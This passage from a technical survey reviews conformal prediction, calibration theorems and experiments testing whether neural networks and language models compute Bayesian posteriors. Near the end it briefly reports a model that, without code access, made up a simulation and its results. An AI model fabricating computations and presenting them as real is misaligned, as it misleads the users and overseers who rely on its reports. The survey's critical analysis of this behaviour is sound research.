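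$$P(\text{the range contains the new value})\ge\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha$$

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) extends the proof to cases where some errors are the same size. These ties can only raise the coverage. If $k$ is larger than $n$, as it would be for a 99% target with 19 days, the range has to include every possible temperature.

This guarantee doesn't require the model to be accurate, because an inaccurate model gets a wide range. It also applies to classifiers, where the "error" can be one minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, even if that probability is badly calibrated.

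However, the coverage is an average over cases. If a tenth of a hospital's patients are children, a method with 90% coverage could be right for every adult and wrong for every child. Calibrating separately for adults and children would fix this. But when patients differ in continuous ways, such as weight or blood pressure, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual without either making further assumptions or giving ranges too wide to be useful.

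The coverage is also an average over the held-out samples the users might have drawn. With 19 independent days, they have about an 8% chance of getting a range that covers fewer than 80% of later days. With 1,000 days, coverage would almost certainly be within three percentage points of 90%.

A related method, the Venn–Abers predictor, gives probabilities instead of ranges. It fits a curve to the held-out cases plus the new one, first assuming that the event happens in the new case and then assuming that it doesn't. One of the assumptions must be right, so one of the two resulting probabilities is calibrated, though nobody knows which. If the two probabilities are far apart, the data provide little information about the case.

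*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes how to apply conformal prediction to language models. The method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each claim a risk score, and deletes those above a threshold. It uses held-out answers with known errors to set the threshold so that, for example, 90% of the filtered answers contain no false claims. An empty answer also meets this target, so the guarantee doesn't show how much useful information remains.

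### When the data change

Exchangeability fails when the cases a system encounters in use differ from those in its sample. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco that then encounters snow in Boston. They note that conformal prediction's usual assumptions fail in all of their examples where better estimates of uncertainty are most needed.

The guarantee can also fail when the system itself changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets, varying the numerical precision of the models' weights and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The models' scores changed even though the tasks stayed the same, so thresholds set for one configuration could be wrong for another. Tests that used the same configuration throughout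 greatly overstated how reliable the models would be in use.

Some changes can be corrected for. Suppose that, among patients with a certain risk score, 10% of the young and 30% of the old have a disease. If 80% of the labelled patients with this score are young, the overall frequency is 14%. At a new hospital where half of such patients are old, it would be 20%. Gupta and colleagues show how to correct the estimate by giving more weight to labelled patients of the kinds that are more common at the new hospital. This requires knowing or estimating how the mix of patients has changed. It also assumes that the disease is as common as before among patients of each kind, which no amount of unlabelled data from the new hospital can confirm.

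One can sometimes prove without any labels that a system is badly calibrated. If a system always gives a probability of 0.7 to both an event and its opposite, its average calibration error is at least 0.2, however often the event occurs. Kato generalized this calculation and used it to test four predictors on two datasets. The lower limit on the error was positive in all seven tests in the main study, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. For a coherent system, the lower limit is always zero, however badly calibrated the system is.

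*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) treats calibration as an outside assumption about held-out data when it certifies systems built on language models. It conjectures that establishing calibration without knowing the true answers is impossible, but leaves the proof for later work.

### Dawid's theorem and its conditions

Theorists have studied whether calibration shows that a system knows anything about what it predicts. They consider forecasters who predict a sequence one day at a time and learn each outcome before the next forecast.

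*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent Bayesian must expect to be calibrated. The theorem applies to a forecaster who has a single, fixed probability distribution over everything that could happen and conditions on each day's events. It covers any infinite set of days an observer picks to check the forecasts. The observer may use anything known the day before, including the forecast, but not the day's outcome, since otherwise the observer could check rain forecasts only on dry days. By the forecaster's own credences, each day's outcome minus its forecast is zero on average, so these differences should cancel out in the long run.

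Dawid also gives conditions under which the forecasts will actually be calibrated. The true distribution must be among the forecaster's hypotheses, it must be identifiable from the data, and the prior must not rule it out. The forecasts then approach the true probabilities.

A misspecified forecaster can still pass a simple calibration test. Suppose a forecaster believes that each day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of other days. With a uniform prior, after $r$ rainy days out of $n$, the forecast for the next day is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. In reality, each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. In the long run it rains on half of all days and the forecasts settle near 0.5, so they are calibrated overall. But checking only the days after rain would reveal the error, because it rains on 80% of them.

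Without assumptions about the weather, no forecaster who follows a fixed rule is guaranteed to be calibrated. If it rains whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise, the forecasts will always be badly miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) proved that no Bayesian prior guarantees calibration on every possible sequence.

### Passing a test without knowledge

A forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that a randomising forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can, with probability 1, be calibrated in the long run on any sequence. This holds even if the weather depends on the forecaster's method and past forecasts, as long as it doesn't depend on the current random choice.

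The proof in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) treats forecasting as a game against nature. Each day the forecaster chooses a probability of rain from a grid, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. A forecaster that knew nature's strategy could calculate each day's chance of rain, round it to the grid, and be almost perfectly calibrated over a long enough period. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games then implies that some randomised strategy does equally well on average without knowing nature's strategy.

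Checking calibration on more subsets of days doesn't solve the problem because, according to Foster and Vohra, a randomising forecaster can eventually be calibrated on every infinite subset of days that a computer program could select using past outcomes.

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result beyond calibration. Suppose a test passes or fails a forecaster based on a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes, and anyone who reports the true probabilities passes with probability at least 95%, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the data can also pass with probability at least 95% on every sequence, by randomising the forecasts. This again follows from the minimax theorem. A forecaster who knew the distribution of the data could pass by reporting the true probabilities, so some randomised strategy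 must pass without that knowledge.

This theorem is about forecasters who set out to pass a known test. Failing a calibration test is still informative. For example, Foster and Vohra cite Philip Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave a 65% probability to scenarios that came true only 15% of the time.

A test can avoid Sandroni's result if it drops one of the theorem's conditions. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) showed that some tests can't be passed without knowledge, but that such tests must use what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructed one. Human experts rarely provide such predictions, but a tester could get them from a program by running it on invented histories. However, these tests have no fixed deadline and may take an extremely long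 time to expose an ignorant forecaster.

A tester can also exploit the forecaster's limited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test for data that may encode a large number followed by its factors. To pass without knowing the process that generates the data, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers efficiently, which most computer scientists think is impossible for ordinary computers. Another option is to assume that the data come from a restricted class of processes. Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues assumed that a forecaster can learn the process from data and will eventually have little left to learn. Their test requires the forecaster to name a date by which its long-range forecasts will be precise. Under this assumption, an informed forecaster passes and an ignorant one can't. If the assumption is wrong, the test may reject a forecaster who knows the true process.

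Comparing two forecasters is easier than judging one. *Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test of fixed length can identify which one, with any required reliability, unless their forecasts are nearly the same. The test compares how much probability each forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred. Suppose one forecaster always says 0.5, while the other says 0.8 or 0.2, and the outcome the second favours happens on 80 of 100 days. The second forecaster gave the observed sequence more than 200 million times the probability that the first did. The test picks the better of these two, but if neither knows the true probabilities, the better one may still be badly wrong.

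## Experiments in which the correct posterior is known

Calibration tests compare forecasts with outcomes because nobody knows the true probabilities of most events. In an artificial task, researchers choose the prior and generate the data, so they can calculate the exact posterior and compare a network's answers with it case by case. This lets them check, on a small scale, the assumption behind Scientist AI that a trained network comes close to the posterior. The task must have too many variants for the network to memorise, because otherwise the network could recall answers from training instead of working them out from the evidence.

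### Networks trained to output posteriors

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, trained networks to do Bayesian inference without programming Bayes' rule into them. They drew tasks from the prior, generated a dataset from each task, hid one answer in each dataset, and trained the network to predict the hidden answer from the rest.

The coin example shows why this should still lead to Bayesian predictions. Suppose each training sequence comes from either a fair coin or one that lands heads 80% of the time, with equal probability. Among sequences that start with heads, the second toss is heads 68.5% of the time, which is also the exact Bayesian prediction. The network's average loss is lowest when it states that frequency. In general,

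$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y\mid x,D)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,D)\big)\big]+\text{constant}$$

where $D$ is the data, $x$ the question, $y$ the hidden answer, $q$ the network's prediction and $P$ the exact Bayesian one. Lowering the loss therefore brings the network closer to the Bayesian prediction, on average over datasets drawn from the prior. The match can be exact only if some setting of the weights produces the Bayesian prediction, and training still has to find that setting.

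Müller and colleagues tested this on Gaussian processes, a standard prior over curves whose posterior has an exact formula. The network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. On a harder version without an exact formula, the network came closer to the posterior than two standard approximations did and ran at least 1,000 times as fast as one of them, a form of MCMC.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

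Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call tasks with a known correct posterior "Bayesian wind tunnels". In their first task, a secret code gives each of 20 symbols a replacement, and no two symbols share one. The network sees some symbols with their replacements and must predict the replacement for a new symbol. The correct posterior gives equal probability to every replacement not yet seen. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, far more than the network could see in training.

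The main measure of error is based on entropy, which describes how spread out a distribution is. The entropy of $n$ equally likely options is $\log_2 n$ bits, so in this task it falls from 4.3 bits at the start to 1 bit when two replacements remain. On 2,000 new codes, the entropy of a 2.67-million-parameter transformer's predictions differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average.

The second task uses hidden Markov models, machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Each sequence comes from a new machine with five states and five symbols. A header gives the machine's probabilities, and the network must update its prediction after every symbol. A transformer of almost the same size had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length, 20 steps. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.0288 bits at 50. Agarwal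 and colleagues take this smooth growth as evidence that the network learned a general updating procedure, although the error at 50 steps was almost 400 times as large as at 20.

They also compared four kinds of network, including the LSTM and Mamba, which compress earlier input into a fixed-size memory, and the MLP, a plain network that receives the whole sequence at once. A third task tested whether each network could recall which item had appeared with a given cue.

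| Network | Secret code: entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov model: entropy error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

An LSTM can keep track of which replacements the code has used, but this one did not learn to follow a hidden state that keeps changing. Agarwal and colleagues say that different training might narrow the gaps. In a fourth task, fitting a line to noisy data, the transformer was again closer to the exact answer than the MLP.

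The transformer's error of 0.049 bits in the table is about 650 times the 0.000075 bits reported for the same task. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the comparison using a smaller model, but they report 2.7 million parameters for that model and 2.68 million for the more accurate one. They also describe the more accurate model as optimised for the task. The headline error of 0.001 to 0.0001 bits therefore describes the best models, and similar networks can do much worse.

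*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) summarises these results with looser figures, giving an entropy error below 0.1 bits for the secret code and a KL divergence below 0.05 bits for the hidden Markov models. The first figure is an upper limit on the same quantity as before. The second is a different measure, because two distributions can differ and still have the same entropy. For example, if the correct probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and a network answers 0.2 and 0.8, its entropy error is zero but its KL divergence is 1.2 bits.

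The original paper reports small divergences of 0.0008 nats for new symbols in the secret code and 0.00011 nats for the hidden Markov models (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The second figure conflicts with the same table's figure for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. An average divergence of 0.00011 nats limits the average total variation to about 0.007, but the paper reports 0.018. Either at least one of the figures is wrong or the two cover different cases.

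All these errors are averages over sampled inputs, so they could hide rare large errors. The paper's plots of individual sequences suggest otherwise, but they cover only eight codes. These experiments don't provide a guarantee for every possible input, as the compact proofs described earlier do for a small transformer.

### Which parts of the network matter

Agarwal and colleagues disabled parts of the transformer to investigate how it works. Removing any single layer from the secret-code network raised its error more than tenfold. Attention heads are components that select which earlier symbols to use, and one head in the first layer mattered far more than any other.

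On the hidden Markov models, a network trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps, the training length, but 0.56 bits at 30 steps and 1.79 bits at 50. Testing only at the training length would have made this network look nearly as good as the full one.

From these tests and the patterns in the activations (the numbers a network computes while processing an input), Agarwal and colleagues propose that the first layer sets out the hypotheses, the middle layers rule some out, and the last layers refine the probabilities. The removals show that the network needs these parts, but are weaker evidence for what each part does, since removing a step from almost any calculation would spoil the result.

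### Inferring the kind of rule

In each wind tunnel, the network faced only one kind of rule. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested whether a transformer could also infer the kind of rule from the evidence. Half of the sequences used an arbitrary code on the numbers 0 to 15, and the other half used a shift, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps around from 15 to 0.

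Suppose the first three examples all fit the same shift. Under an arbitrary code, the second example would fit the shift set by the first with probability 1/15, and the third would then fit with probability 1/14. The evidence therefore favours a shift by 210 to 1, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.995. The correct prediction for the next number has an entropy of only 0.056 bits. The prediction of a network that only ruled out numbers already used would have an entropy of 3.7 bits.

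A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this task with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. Dalal and colleagues then gave the numbers new random names in every sequence, with a key to the names at the start. Renaming makes no difference to Bayes' rule, but the error rose to 1.28 bits. A model with 316 million parameters did little better, at 1.17 bits.

The error was only 0.009 bits when the arbitrary names stayed the same throughout training, so the names alone did not cause the problem. The key was not too hard to read either, since one network learned to translate the names back into numbers with 100% accuracy. But a network that had to translate the names and then apply a shift was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

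Changing names did no harm when the rule required no arithmetic. When the code swapped symbols in pairs, so that A became B whenever B became A, the transformer's error was about 0.01 bits with or without renaming. But success on this task was a poor guide to success on a very similar one. The transformer failed on rules of the form $y=ax+b$ (with wraparound) even when the names were fixed. Its error was 1.11 bits, and a model nine times as large had an error of 1.12 bits.

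Dalal and colleagues also tested five commercial language models, all now superseded, on the swapping task. The models' entropy errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits. These are rough estimates, based on either the five most likely answers or 20 samples per question.

### Which prior a network learns

Even an artificial task may have more than one reasonable prior. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) trained transformers on a fixed list of regression problems. An exact Bayesian whose prior covers only that list can never learn a problem outside it. Transformers trained on up to about 64 problems closely matched this Bayesian and could not solve new problems, while those trained on more than about 2,900 departed from it and could.

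A verifier that required the exact posterior for the training list would therefore have rejected the more useful network. A better specification would use a prior over all the problems that users might pose, but someone has to choose that prior.

### Reading beliefs from activations

The experiments described so far compare a network's outputs with the posterior, while others look for the posterior inside the network. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who doesn't know where the cycle started can be sure after seeing "01" that the next digit is the random one. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

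After either "01" or "10", the next digit is 0 with probability 1/2. But the digit following that one is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second. An ideal predictor must therefore track its full belief about the hidden state, as well as its prediction for the next digit.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the output of similar machines. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that estimates the correct belief from the activations. For a machine with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and the probe recovered this pattern. The probe also worked on the 80% of cases held back from fitting. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, the pattern disappeared.

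Another machine had 36 possible belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The network therefore retained information about later symbols, although it was trained only to predict the next one.

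*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports the same patterns in trained LSTMs and other recurrent networks, but not in networks with random weights. This need not conflict with the LSTM's failure in the wind tunnel, where every sequence came from a new machine. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two machines that influence each other, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992 for each.

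In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models rather than specially trained networks. They gave each model 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model and fitted probes to its activations near the end of the sequence. Across 40 hidden Markov models, the best probes had an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions, however, were typically about as accurate as those of a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

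Other work suggests caution about such probes. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a group of features can seem to encode a mixture of hypotheses when each feature only responds to a different range of contexts. Predictions and interventions both supported the belief interpretation for only one of the clusters it examined. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that some beliefs lie along curved surfaces in the activations, so a probe that uses a single linear direction can measure them incorrectly.

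### Whether the network uses the belief

A probe can decode a belief that the network never uses. For example, if the activations store the last few symbols, a probe may be able to calculate the posterior from them even if the network doesn't. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their transformers used the decoded beliefs to carry out Bayesian updating.

To test whether a network uses its belief, Balcells and colleagues altered the activations at the last ten positions to represent a different one. The model's predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied, especially when the change was in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

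This is better evidence than decoding alone, but the effect could come entirely from the part of the activations that represents the next-letter prediction. A belief about the hidden state determines that prediction, so changing one usually changes the other. Balcells and colleagues changed the belief while leaving the prediction fixed, and found that the change persisted in later layers. They did not establish whether the change affected predictions further ahead.

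In the wind-tunnel transformers, some activations in the last layer lay mostly along one direction, ordered by entropy. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar direction in Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, and removed it from five layers at once. The correlation between position along this direction and the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the accuracy of the model's stated uncertainty changed by less than 1%. They conclude that the direction is a trace of the calculation, not the mechanism that performs it. A safety monitor that read uncertainty from such a direction might work in normal conditions, but it could miss a change in the calculation that determines the output.

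### Production language models

Agarwal and colleagues looked for the wind-tunnel patterns in several families of language model, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. They report low-dimensional activations in all of them. They expected prompts about a single subject to concentrate the activations along fewer directions. With mathematics prompts, the share of variation along the two main directions rose from 51% to 74% in Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 61% to 64% in Phi-2. The paper gives inconsistent figures for Pythia-410M with mixed prompts, attributing about 80% of the variation to the main direction in one place and 12–25% in another.

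They also tested whether five of the models update on evidence in a prompt. Each prompt gave up to eight examples, such as "happy is positive", and then a new word to label. The average difference between the model's entropy and the calculated Bayesian value ranged from 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.59 bits for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

These errors are harder to interpret than those in the wind tunnels, because the calculation assumed a prior and likelihood that the models had not learned in training and the prompts did not state. The likelihood used weights of 0.9 and 0.1, although the prompts labelled words correctly only 70% of the time. A model that relied on the ordinary meaning of "happy" could update perfectly from its own prior and still give a different answer from the calculated one.

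This difficulty is greater for ordinary text, which has no agreed prior or likelihood and so no agreed posterior. Researchers can still check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, for example with the martingale test described in the next section.

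## Tests of whether language models update by Bayes' rule

Researchers have to decide which of a language model's numbers is its credence before they can test whether the model updates that credence by Bayes' rule when given evidence.

### Measuring a model's credence

At least four quantities could count as a language model's degree of belief: the probability it gives to a word, the number it states when asked, the frequency of an answer among repeated samples, and a value that a probe decodes from its activations. Suppose a model has seen 75 heads in 100 tosses. If a tester asks for the chance of heads, the model may answer 0.75. If the tester asks it to predict the next toss, it may give the word "heads" a probability of 0.99, because heads is the best single guess. About 99 of 100 samples would then be "heads".

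Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that models choose as if they weighted the features of each option probabilistically, but have only limited ability to report which features drive their choices. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) has a model secretly pick an object for a game of twenty questions. The paper distinguishes open contradictions from cases where the model's internal belief drifts to a different object while its answers remain consistent with one another.

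A model's actions may not reveal its credences, because different credences can lead to the same choice. Suppose someone rates the nuisance of carrying an umbrella at 2. If they rate getting wet at 10, the umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 0.2. If they rate getting wet at 4, the chance has to be above 0.5. A person with an umbrella could therefore have a credence of 0.3 and a strong dislike of getting wet, or a credence of 0.6 and a mild one. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether models' stated probabilities match their actions, and treats this as a separate question from coherence. An agent could act faithfully on its credences even if they broke the rules of probability.

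Knowing a model's credences before and after the evidence is also not enough to tell whether it updated by Bayes' rule. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes a 2016 result by Shmaya and Yariv that a set of credences is consistent with Bayes' rule whenever the prior lies strictly between the possible posteriors (or, with more than two hypotheses, inside the region they span). Suppose someone's credence that a coin is biased goes from 0.5 to 0.9 after heads and to 0.4 after tails. These updates are wrong for the two coins in the earlier example, but correct for someone who expected heads only 20% of the time, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) notes that if nothing restricts how the evidence might have arisen, Bayesian updating may have essentially no testable implications. A useful test must therefore specify the likelihoods or get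 them from the model.

### The martingale property

Before seeing the evidence, a Bayesian expects the posterior to equal the prior on average. To prove this, multiply each possible posterior by the probability of the evidence that would lead to it, and add up the results:

$$\sum_d P(d)\,P(H\mid d)=\sum_d P(H\text{ and }d)=P(H)$$

Under the martingale property, the average of the possible updated credences, weighted by their probabilities, equals the current credence. In the coin example, the credence that the coin is biased starts at 0.5. It rises to 0.615 after heads, which has probability 0.65, and falls to 0.286 after tails, which has probability 0.35. The average is 0.65 × 0.615 + 0.35 × 0.286 = 0.5. Somebody who jumped to 0.9 after heads, but updated correctly after tails, would have an average of 0.685. They could predict that their credence would rise on average, so they should have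 raised it already.

The property is necessary for Bayesian updating but not sufficient. A system that always stays at 0.5 satisfies it, since 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.5. A system that updates in the wrong direction, to 0.385 after heads and 0.714 after tails, also satisfies it. Its average is 0.5, although it treats heads as evidence that the coin is fair.

The average also has to weight outcomes by the reasoner's own probabilities. A perfect Bayesian's credence that a coin is biased will tend to rise if every coin it encounters is biased.

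### Continuing a sequence of data

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. They gave a model a list of data points, let it continue the list many times, and checked whether its predictions drifted. A Bayesian who thinks the order of the data is irrelevant must give the same forecast for the next toss as for the tenth toss from now. In the coin example, both forecasts are 0.685 after one head.

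The models tested were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In one experiment, they saw 50 coin tosses and generated more. When they generated 25, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian with a uniform prior, though GPT-4 often did not. When they generated 100, they left that range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed at the setting shown in the paper's main results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a list of 80 invented patients, each described in words as having or lacking a symptom and a disease.

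Falck and colleagues concentrated on short continuations because small errors accumulate over many steps. They also acknowledge that their datasets are small and artificial.

A language model generates one token at a time, so its token probabilities always multiply out to a single distribution over whole texts. Failing the test shows that this distribution depends on the order of the data, not that the model is incoherent in general. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin was changing would fail too. Falck and colleagues reply that in many uses the order is known not to matter. In a clinical trial, for example, a model that fills in missing patients should not give different results depending on which patient it fills in first.

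*LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) accepts that transformers violate the martingale property but argues that they make optimal use of information on average. Even if that is right, a user gets the answer for only one ordering of the data.

### The direction and size of updates

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, obtained the likelihoods from the models themselves. One of their examples concerns a speaker whose favourite author may be Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The model gives a probability to each name, then to each name after the sentence "I prefer reading social observers", and finally to that sentence after each name. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the authors and $x$ is the evidence, Bayes' rule requires

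$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

The left side is the update the model made, and the right side is the update it should have made. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two across 6,460 cases from ten categories.

The study covered five families of base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. The coefficient rose from 0.477 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters to 0.743 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906.

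Correlation does not measure the size of the updates, however. A model that always moved its log-odds by half the correct amount would still have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope, which should be 1 but was lower for every model. The largest Qwen model had a slope of 0.48, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 typically multiplied them by about 3. About a quarter of that model's updates went in the wrong direction, compared with half for a model that guessed.

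Imran and colleagues don't know why the models updated too little. Noise in the measured likelihoods would flatten the slope even for a model that updated well. They also caution that the probability of a phrase may be a poor measure of a credence that guides action. The chance that someone writes a sentence depends on style and topic as well as on whether the sentence is true.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) instead compared models' predictions with exact answers. It tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. In the simplest task, a model saw 100 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and predicted the next toss after each one. With a uniform prior, the correct probability of heads after 75 heads in 100 tosses is 76/102, or 0.745.

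Larger models distinguished better between coins with different biases. Smaller models often gave probabilities too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The measurement method may explain part of the larger models' error, because the researchers asked for a prediction and measured the probability the model assigned to the answer "heads". As in the example above, a model that answers with its best guess will look overconfident on this measure even if it would state the correct probability when asked.

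In another task, models saw a user's film ratings and had to infer which of four types the user belonged to, then predict a further rating. Larger models identified the type better, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Inferring a hidden fact and using it to predict therefore seem to be separate abilities.

### Does reasoning entrench a belief?

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, treated this reasoning as a series of updates and asked whether the starting credence predicts the direction of change. They fitted the line

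$$b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}}=\beta_1 b_{\text{before}}+\beta_0$$

over many questions. The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. With a score of 0.1, and no change on average for credences of 0.5, a credence of 0.9 tends to rise by 0.04 and a credence of 0.1 tends to fall by 0.04. He and colleagues call this pattern belief entrenchment.

The tests covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Llama 4 models. The tasks were forecasting questions, debates about values from an internet forum, and decisions about whether to accept research papers. Each model was tested with no special instruction, an instruction to think critically, and an instruction to favour its initial view. With written reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instruction. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and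 0.103 for debates about values. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

On the forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were less accurate than answering 0.5 every time. He et al. say they did not demonstrate this link for paper decisions, possibly because acceptance is a noisy judgement.

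The credences came from a judge, usually GPT-4o, which read each step of the reasoning and rated the confidence it expressed. Ratings by two people correlated with the judge's at 0.88 on 20 questions and 0.72 on 18. Random errors in rating the starting credence would push the score below zero, so they can't explain the positive results. A systematic error might explain them if models have settled on an answer but open with cautious language. The judge would then rate their early credences too close to 0.5, and their confidence would seem to grow in whichever direction they already leaned.

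The score also averages over real questions, whereas the martingale property averages over the reasoner's own probabilities. If a Bayesian gives 0.7 to events that happen 90% of the time and 0.3 to events that happen 10% of the time, the high credences will tend to rise and the low ones to fall as evidence comes in. This produces a positive score without any error in updating. A positive score may therefore reflect underconfident starting credences.

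### Exact posteriors, with and without reasoning

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran the most direct test of recent models in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They first used Dutch books to test coherence. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by someone's own credences but together guarantee a loss. If a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, it should be willing to pay a total of 1.1 for two tickets, one on each outcome, of which at most one will pay out 1.

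Three models gave probabilities for related future events in 30 scenarios. When each question came in a separate chat, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions came in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only one scenario allowed a Dutch book for Gemma 4 31B. In separate chats, the models could not see their earlier answers to keep new ones consistent with them.

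To test updating, Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a set of puzzles about proteins. The proteins are invented, so a model can't recall the answers from training. The prompt states the prior, the distribution of each protein's attributes, and how each experiment's result depends on them. In one small example, there are four equally likely proteins, and an experiment gives a reading of −1.4657. The likelihood of this reading is 0.354 for the first protein, about 0.012 for the third, and practically zero for the other two. The correct posterior for the first protein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 without reasoning, and 0.967 when it reasoned through the likelihoods step by step.

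The main experiment used eight proteins and up to six experiments per run, with 40 runs. All five models tested without reasoning were far from the correct posterior. After choosing their own experiments, they gave the true protein at least 30 percentage points less credence than an exact Bayesian that also chose its own. The three models that supported reasoning came close to the exact posterior when they used it, regardless of how many experiments they had seen. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut short when the model ran out of tokens. Models also used thousands of tokens to recheck correct answers.

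Reasoning failed on a harder version, in which the likelihoods have no formula and a solver has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need to simulate, but without a way to run code, it made up a simulation and its results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, its approximation was too crude. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a correct program. The table shows its posteriors for one example after two experiments.

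| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

The zeros in the fourth column are the most harmful errors, because no later evidence can raise a credence from zero.

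When the model succeeded with code, it turned a full description of the problem into a Python program, and the program did the updating. This is useful for verification, because a person or a proof assistant can examine a short program much more easily than a network's weights. But the prompt supplied the prior and the likelihoods. In most real problems the model would have to supply them, and it might get them wrong. The experiment also doesn't show that a model would use such a program when nobody presents the task as a probability problem.

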